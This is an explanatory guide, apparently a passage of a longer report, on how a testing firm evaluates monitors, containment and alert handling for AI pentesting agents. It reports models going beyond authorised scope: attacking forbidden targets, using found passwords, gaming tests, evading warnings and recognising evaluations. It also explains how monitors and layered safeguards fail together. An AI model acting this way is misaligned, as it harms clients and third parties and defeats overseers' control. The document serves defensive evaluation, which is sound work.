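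When the model's provider reviews flagged content, people the client didn't choose can read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and that its approved reviewers can read it through a logged process. The testing firm can't delete Anthropic's copy on the schedule PT-014 sets for the firm's own evidence, so it should tell Pellworth about that copy before anyone signs.

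### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for customer-held data, which entered public beta on 23 November. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated companies had asked for review by their own staff, who were already cleared to read sensitive records.

| | Review by Anthropic | EFS |
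|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic, usually for 30 days | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days |
| Search for suspicious patterns | Automated | Automated |
| Human investigation | Reviewers whom Anthropic approves | The customer's security team |
| Main weakness | Outsiders may read the client's secrets | The customer investigates its own staff and agents |

The case file lists the type of harm, the case's status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a process in which the customer's team reviews those transcripts and responds within seven calendar days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the underlying data.

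A customer may hold the safety data without being able to read it. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that EFS stores the data in a protected form that the customer's own staff can't read directly. A testing firm should therefore keep its own transcripts and make sure it can match them to the numbers in a case file. It also has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

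EFS suits an honest company with a capable security team. It protects less against a dishonest company, which could dismiss its own cases, although Anthropic would still know that an alert had occurred. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention members of its cyber programme, who by default must accept human review of flags, so a firm with Red Team Access should ask whether it may use EFS.

Anthropic presented EFS in September mainly as a way to detect misuse. The signals it named were attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. In a reduced-safeguard tier, the customer has ordered the kind of work that the first signal detects. The credential signal is more useful there, because it might catch an agent that logs in with a password it found.

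By November, the stated purpose of EFS was wider. Help Net Security reported that it can also help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. But Pellworth has asked its agent to get into PAY-DB this way. Only PT-014 shows which databases are in scope, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe checking an agent's actions against what the customer has authorised.

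EFS may well catch an agent that carries stolen credentials from one session to the next, which a reviewer of single sessions could miss. It seems much less likely to detect a hidden payload in a requested exploit or a flaw missing from a report. Abdullahi lists several exclusions from EFS's coverage, including code-execution containers, uploaded files, batch results and session data from Claude Managed Agents. Parts of a penetration test could fall under these exclusions.

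After warning Anthropic, the firm can test EFS in a replica, using the same matched pairs it uses for its own reviewer. If EFS opens a case for both versions of a pair or for neither, the firm's own scope reviewer has to distinguish authorised work from a breach.

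## Evaluating the whole arrangement before access opens

Pellworth's testing firm now has an authorisation, a contained network, a reviewer, checks on deliverables and rules for alerts. Each of these can work when tested separately and still fail in combination with the others. The reviewer might flag a forbidden login within seconds but send the alert to a mailbox that nobody reads at 23:00. The firm therefore needs to test the whole arrangement before the agent starts work.

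### Testing what users will run

A firm learns little about a reduced-safeguard tier by testing the ordinary product. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code that shows a flaw is real) under standard safeguards and 90% under Daybreak Blue's reduced safeguards. For red-teaming tasks, it completed 8% and 66%. A firm that tested only the standard version would see very little of the material its reviewer will have to read.

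The test should use the same model version, tier, instructions and API as the real job. The API matters because OpenAI's monitoring can't stop an agent on some APIs. The person who answers alerts at night should also take part, without knowing which night the test will happen.

The firm should run each case twice in a replica, once with the monitors only recording and once with them able to stop the agent. The recording run shows what the agent would do if nothing stopped it, and the other run shows how quickly the firm can stop it.

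Tests also need to last as long as the real sessions. OpenAI tested always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, on long series of tasks. The authorised scope often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None was severe, but a 20-minute test would probably underestimate how often breaches occur in a four-hour session.

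### Four kinds of session

Test sessions differ in whether the customer requested dangerous output and whether the agent stayed within its authorisation. Together these give four cells.

| | Every action authorised | One action not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous output requested | The agent writes an exploit and runs it on PAY-WEB | The agent also runs the exploit on the payslip supplier's server |
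| Ordinary output requested | The agent drafts a report from its notes | While drafting the report, the agent logs in to PAY-DB with a password it found |

Someone writing a test in a hurry will probably think only of the two obvious cells, attacks on outsiders (top right) and routine reports (bottom left). A monitor that just flags exploit code would classify 100 sessions of each correctly. If the test adds 100 sessions from each of the other two cells, the same monitor wrongly flags the 100 legitimate exploit sessions and misses the 100 forbidden logins. It then catches half of the violations and flags half of the legitimate sessions, which is no better than tossing a coin.

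A test with only the easy cells can also lead a firm to buy the wrong monitor. The scope reviewer from the earlier example catches 80% of violations and flags 1% of legitimate sessions. On the easy cells, it would score worse than the content monitor, which would catch every violation and flag no legitimate sessions.

The firm should report results for each row separately, because most sessions in a reduced-safeguard tier belong in the top row, and good results on ordinary work could hide poor results in that row. Each test session also needs an authorisation clear enough to show which column it belongs in. OpenAI reported that AISI considers the gap in its own instructions about the open internet a possible cause of its July incident.

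OpenAI has run a test of its automatic reviewer that covers much of the bottom row. It had Astra edit records of its employees' work with dots so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission for it. It made 30 cases for each of six kinds of violation, and also gave the reviewer 5,000 unedited requests to see how often it would block normal work. The reviewer performed well overall, and slightly worse when the authorisation was ambiguous. A penetration-testing firm could edit its own exploit sessions in the same way to fill the top row.

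OpenAI's evidence on monitoring in the top row is incomplete. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target during an exploit task, and a monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. OpenAI suggests this is unsurprising because the actions were so incriminating. But OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate for runs in which Astra attacked only the assigned target, so it is unclear whether the monitor recognised that the target was forbidden or reacted to the attack itself.

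A biology laboratory can build the same four-cell table by pairing ordinary and hazardous protocols with approved and altered versions. The change from 10 units to 14 in step 7 would go in the altered column, whether the protocol was ordinary or hazardous.

### Four measures

*Unauthorised effects* is the share of sessions in which the agent reads, changes, sends or uses up something outside its authorisation. The firm should count blocked attempts separately, because they show how the agent behaves even when containment prevents harm.

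*Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate* is the share of violations that the reviewer flags when it is set to flag, say, 1% of legitimate sessions. Without a fixed rate, a reviewer could improve its detection score by flagging more of everything. The firm can choose the rate based on the staff time available. It should calibrate the reviewer on legitimate exploit sessions, since a reviewer that rarely flags legitimate reports might still flag most legitimate exploits. It should then measure detection on different sessions, or the result will look too good.

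*Time to stop* runs from the agent's first unauthorised action to the last effect of anything it started. It includes the time taken to notice the problem before an alert and the time any scripts keep running after the model's last response. A mean can't be calculated when some agents are never stopped, so the firm should report the median and the share stopped within a set limit, such as five minutes.

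*Legitimate work completed* is the share of assigned tasks that the agent finishes within its scope. Without this measure, an agent that refused every task would look ideal. An honest report that the agent found no way in also counts as a completed task, so the firm needs to know in advance which targets can be broken in order to check these reports.

Work that the agent completed by cheating should count as zero. METR, which estimates how long a task AI models can complete, got results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

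### Choosing between two systems

The table gives invented results for two complete systems, each with its own agent, containment and reviewer. Each system handled 1,000 ordinary sessions and 200 seeded violations.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unauthorised effect | 2 of 1,000 | 6 of 1,000 |
| Seeded violations detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | 70% | 90% |
| Median time to stop | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
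| Legitimate tasks completed | 60% | 85% |

System A causes fewer unauthorised effects and stops sooner, while System B detects more and gets more work done. If each reviewer catches real violations as often as seeded ones, the two systems leave the same number undetected:

*System A: 2 × 30% = 0.6 per 1,000 sessions*

*System B: 6 × 10% = 0.6 per 1,000 sessions*

The choice depends on where the agent will work. If an agent copies ten records a second, it would copy 600 in one minute and 7,200 in 12 minutes. Pellworth should therefore prefer System A on the live payroll system. In a replica filled with invented records, a slow stop does little harm, and System B would complete 250 more tasks in every 1,000.

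The difference between 2 and 6 unauthorised effects could easily be due to chance, so the firm shouldn't base its choice on that row alone. A single combined score would hide both this uncertainty and the difference between the two settings.

### OpenAI's test with forbidden targets

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It planted extra answers in services that were near the assigned target but off limits to the agent. Breaking into one of these services took about as much effort as some of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so an agent that kept failing at its assigned task had an easier but forbidden way to get an answer.

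OpenAI announced on 1 September that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Two days later, the system card gave Sol's rate as 55.4%. In a slightly updated version of the test, published on 22 September, Sol tried in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%, while Astra again made no attempts. The card's 48% figure for Sol comes from an unrelated AISI test of how often models follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning.

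The card's text doesn't give the number of runs, but its percentages imply a minimum. In the updated test, Sol solved the assigned task legitimately in 0.3% of runs. A single success rounds to 0.3% only if there were at least 286 runs, and more successes would require more. If Astra had at least as many runs as Sol, the 3 ÷ *n* rule puts its true rate below about 1%.

The bound would be about 5% if the 286 runs were five attempts at each of about 57 tasks and Astra always behaved the same way on a given task.

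The result also depends on how OpenAI classifies the agent's actions. When OpenAI repeated the test with different time budgets for Astra, it flagged one run as an attempt, then decided after manual review that the flag was a false positive.

How often Sol tries to cheat depends heavily on the test. In AISI's cyber tests, it tried to cheat 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal as cheating. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that Sol was likely to fail, so neither its figure nor AISI's predicts how often a customer's agent would break the rules.

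On 9 September, OpenAI clarified that it had not built training exercises to match this test or to recreate the Hugging Face incident, though Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they came up in other tasks. OpenAI therefore presents the test as a check on whether Astra also avoids such behaviour when it has an unfamiliar opportunity to misbehave. It also warns that two planted services in unusually hard challenges provide limited evidence about other tasks.

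OpenAI says it built two other tests, one on obeying warnings and one on the automatic reviewer, after Astra's training had finished. It says only that it developed the ExploitGym test after the July incident, which is a weaker guarantee that the test didn't influence training.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, finds the drop to zero discouraging. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he says it suggests "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI fixed particular bad behaviours without fixing what drives them. Other tests give this view some support: Astra still tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs, and it often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations. If it had learned a general rule about staying in scope, its improvement should have been more even across tests.

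The unevenness is easy to exaggerate, though. In realistic office tasks, Astra did two to three times better than Sol when the models had a written approval policy, and more than five times better when they didn't. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives only the lower figure.

The result gives customers a good reason to prefer Astra to Sol for exploit work that may have no solution, but it is much weaker evidence that Astra can work without containment.

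### When the model knows it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. A model that recognises a test might avoid a forbidden server because it expects someone to be checking, or attack it because it thinks the server isn't real. Either way, the result would be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in real work.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days in six simulated environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of those days. At one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo could not make the same comparison with Sol because it could not read Sol's reasoning.

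In the labelling task described earlier, Astra's falsification rate was 0.17%, far below Sol's 36%. (The LessWrong post gives Sol's rate as 0.36%, which greatly understates the improvement.) Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", citing Astra's awareness of the tests and the short time available.

Could evaluation awareness explain the zero in the ExploitGym test? Suppose that Astra would attack as often as Sol when it didn't recognise the test, and never when it did. To keep its overall rate below 1%, Astra would have to miss the clues in fewer than about 2% of runs:

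*1% ÷ 56% ≈ 1.8%*

It would therefore have to recognise at least 98% of the runs as tests. The LessWrong post, which reads its figures from charts in the first version of the system card, reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned grading in only about half of the runs. But Astra may have recognised many more tests without mentioning it, because it writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

Sol's results suggest that recognising a test isn't enough to make a model behave. The same post reports that Sol's reasoning mentioned grading or monitoring in about 98% of runs, yet it attacked in most of them. Awareness could explain Astra's zero only if Astra also cared much more than Sol about being caught. OpenAI also found that Astra's remarks about grading were mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, not whether the forbidden services were a trap.

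Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that a fall of 50–75% in attempts would have been reassuring, but that a fall to almost zero is alarming because the model would certainly have been caught. This conclusion is too strong, since a model that had really learned to respect its scope would also score zero. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely under both explanations leaves the odds between them unchanged. The zero is strong evidence against a third explanation, that Astra ignores scope, because a model that attacked in 5% of runs would almost never get through 286 without an attempt.

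OpenAI also compared the models on continuations of real coding sessions, where there should be fewer clues that they were being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

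A testing firm can use the same method by starting test cases from real past sessions, removing clues such as a server called "target-1", and reporting separately on the runs in which the agent mentions a test. If the agent behaves much worse in the runs where it doesn't mention one, the firm should rely on the rate from those runs. The first weeks of real work should then count as part of the evaluation, and people should read more sessions during those weeks than they will later.

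### Layers that fail together

Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1% of sessions, containment fails 5% of the time, and the reviewer misses 10% of violations. It is tempting to multiply the three:

*0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 0.005%*

That is one undetected breach in 20,000 sessions. But the calculation is correct only if the failures are independent. The general formula is

*chance of an undetected breach = chance of an attempt × chance that containment fails during an attempt × chance that the reviewer misses an attempt that gets through*

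The second and third numbers may be much higher than the 5% and 10% that the firm measured across all its tests. Suppose 10% of sessions are hard ones, in which the agent works on a live system with no usable flaw. In those sessions, the agent is more likely to look for another way in, the containment has more gaps, and the logs mix the agent's actions with those of employees.

| Sessions | Share of all sessions | Agent makes an attempt | Containment would fail | Reviewer would miss a breach |
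|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 32% | 55% |
| Overall | 100% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall figures are the same as before, but all the attempts now happen where the other two layers are weakest. Even if the layers are independent within the hard sessions, the chance of an undetected breach is

*0.10 × 0.10 × 0.32 × 0.55 = 0.00176, or about 0.18%*

The firm should expect about 18 undetected breaches in 10,000 sessions, rather than one in 20,000. The worst case consistent with the overall figures is 1%, if every attempt succeeds undetected.

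The agent can also cause the failures to occur together. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made that monitor less effective. An agent that tries to break a rule may therefore be harder to catch than the average agent. Dependence sometimes helps, though. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox may cause crashes and strange network traffic, so the reviewer may do better than usual in those sessions.

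Developers can try to make safeguards less likely to fail together. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. A testing firm can use a reviewer from another company and a firewall that doesn't share a login service with the sandbox, but the firm still has to measure how much the failures overlap.

Measuring this directly is impractical. To show that undetected breaches occur in fewer than 0.005% of sessions, the firm would need 60,000 sessions without one. A cheaper method is to have a script make harmless versions of forbidden attempts in the replica, such as connecting to a decoy server, with all the layers running. If none of 300 independent attempts gets past both containment and the reviewer, the chance that one does is below about 1%. If the agent itself also makes no attempts in 300 ordinary sessions, then

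*1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 sessions*

The firm can multiply these two numbers because the second applies only once an attempt has begun. Both bounds hold at once with at least 90% confidence if the sessions represent real work and the scripted attempts resemble what an agent would do. The tests should include many hard sessions, and the firm should calculate separate bounds for them.

### When to open, narrow or close access

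The firm can put its evidence into a safety case, which should state a claim that later events could prove wrong, such as that fewer than 1 session in 1,000 will contain an unauthorised effect that nobody notices. The tests above would support a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the claim would hold even if real attempts got through ten times as often as scripted ones. The case should also list the assumptions behind the figures, such as the model version and the kinds of attempt tested.

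Before access opens, when nobody is under pressure to finish a client's job, the firm should write down the conditions for changing it. The numbers here are only examples.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Open, starting in a replica | The firm has tested all four kinds of session in the user's configuration, the safety case supports the claim, someone has rehearsed the shutdown, and staff can check every expected alert |
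| Narrow, for example to shorter sessions or a replica only | The provider updates the model or its safeguards, the false-alarm rate doubles, serious alerts wait more than a day, or an audit finds a kind of violation that the reviewer misses |
| Close | An unauthorised effect reaches an outsider, the agent alters its records, the shutdown fails, or the firm loses the logs it needs to find out what happened |
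| Reopen | The firm knows the cause, has added the case to its tests, and has passed the whole evaluation again |

A model update should narrow access even if the new version is better, because the earlier tests were run on a different model. Someone whose project would stop if access closed should not hold the power to close it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

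OpenAI opened Astra in stages. Its staff could use the model only after it had passed alignment tests, and their use was restricted at first. Outside the company, a small group of testers got its advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. ITPro reported that OpenAI later declined to release a successor to Astra because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

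Some of OpenAI's conditions are too vague for outsiders to check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at Astra's launch to hold back further scaling if the company's ability to monitor its models falls below "a certain level". Transformer points out that if Astra's decline in monitorability hasn't reached that level, it isn't clear what the level is. OpenAI can move an unstated threshold each time a new model approaches it. The testing firm can avoid this problem by naming the test and the score, such as detection of 80% of seeded violations at a 1% false-alarm rate.

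Outside assessments can test assumptions that a customer has no way to check. OpenAI has announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions.
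- **METR** will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts).
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

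Depending on the task, assessors can also see source code, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. This could address one of the weaknesses Apollo described in September, when it had only three days. Comparing saved versions might also show whether a model stopped attacking forbidden targets around when it began to recognise tests.

OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed their tasks, and it acknowledges that the work also supports its commitments under a White House accord. None of the announced tasks covers a customer's own authorisation, network, reviewer and night staff. Pellworth could ask a second testing firm to run the four kinds of session on the finished arrangement. That firm should write its own cases and keep them secret from the people who built the system until the test ends.
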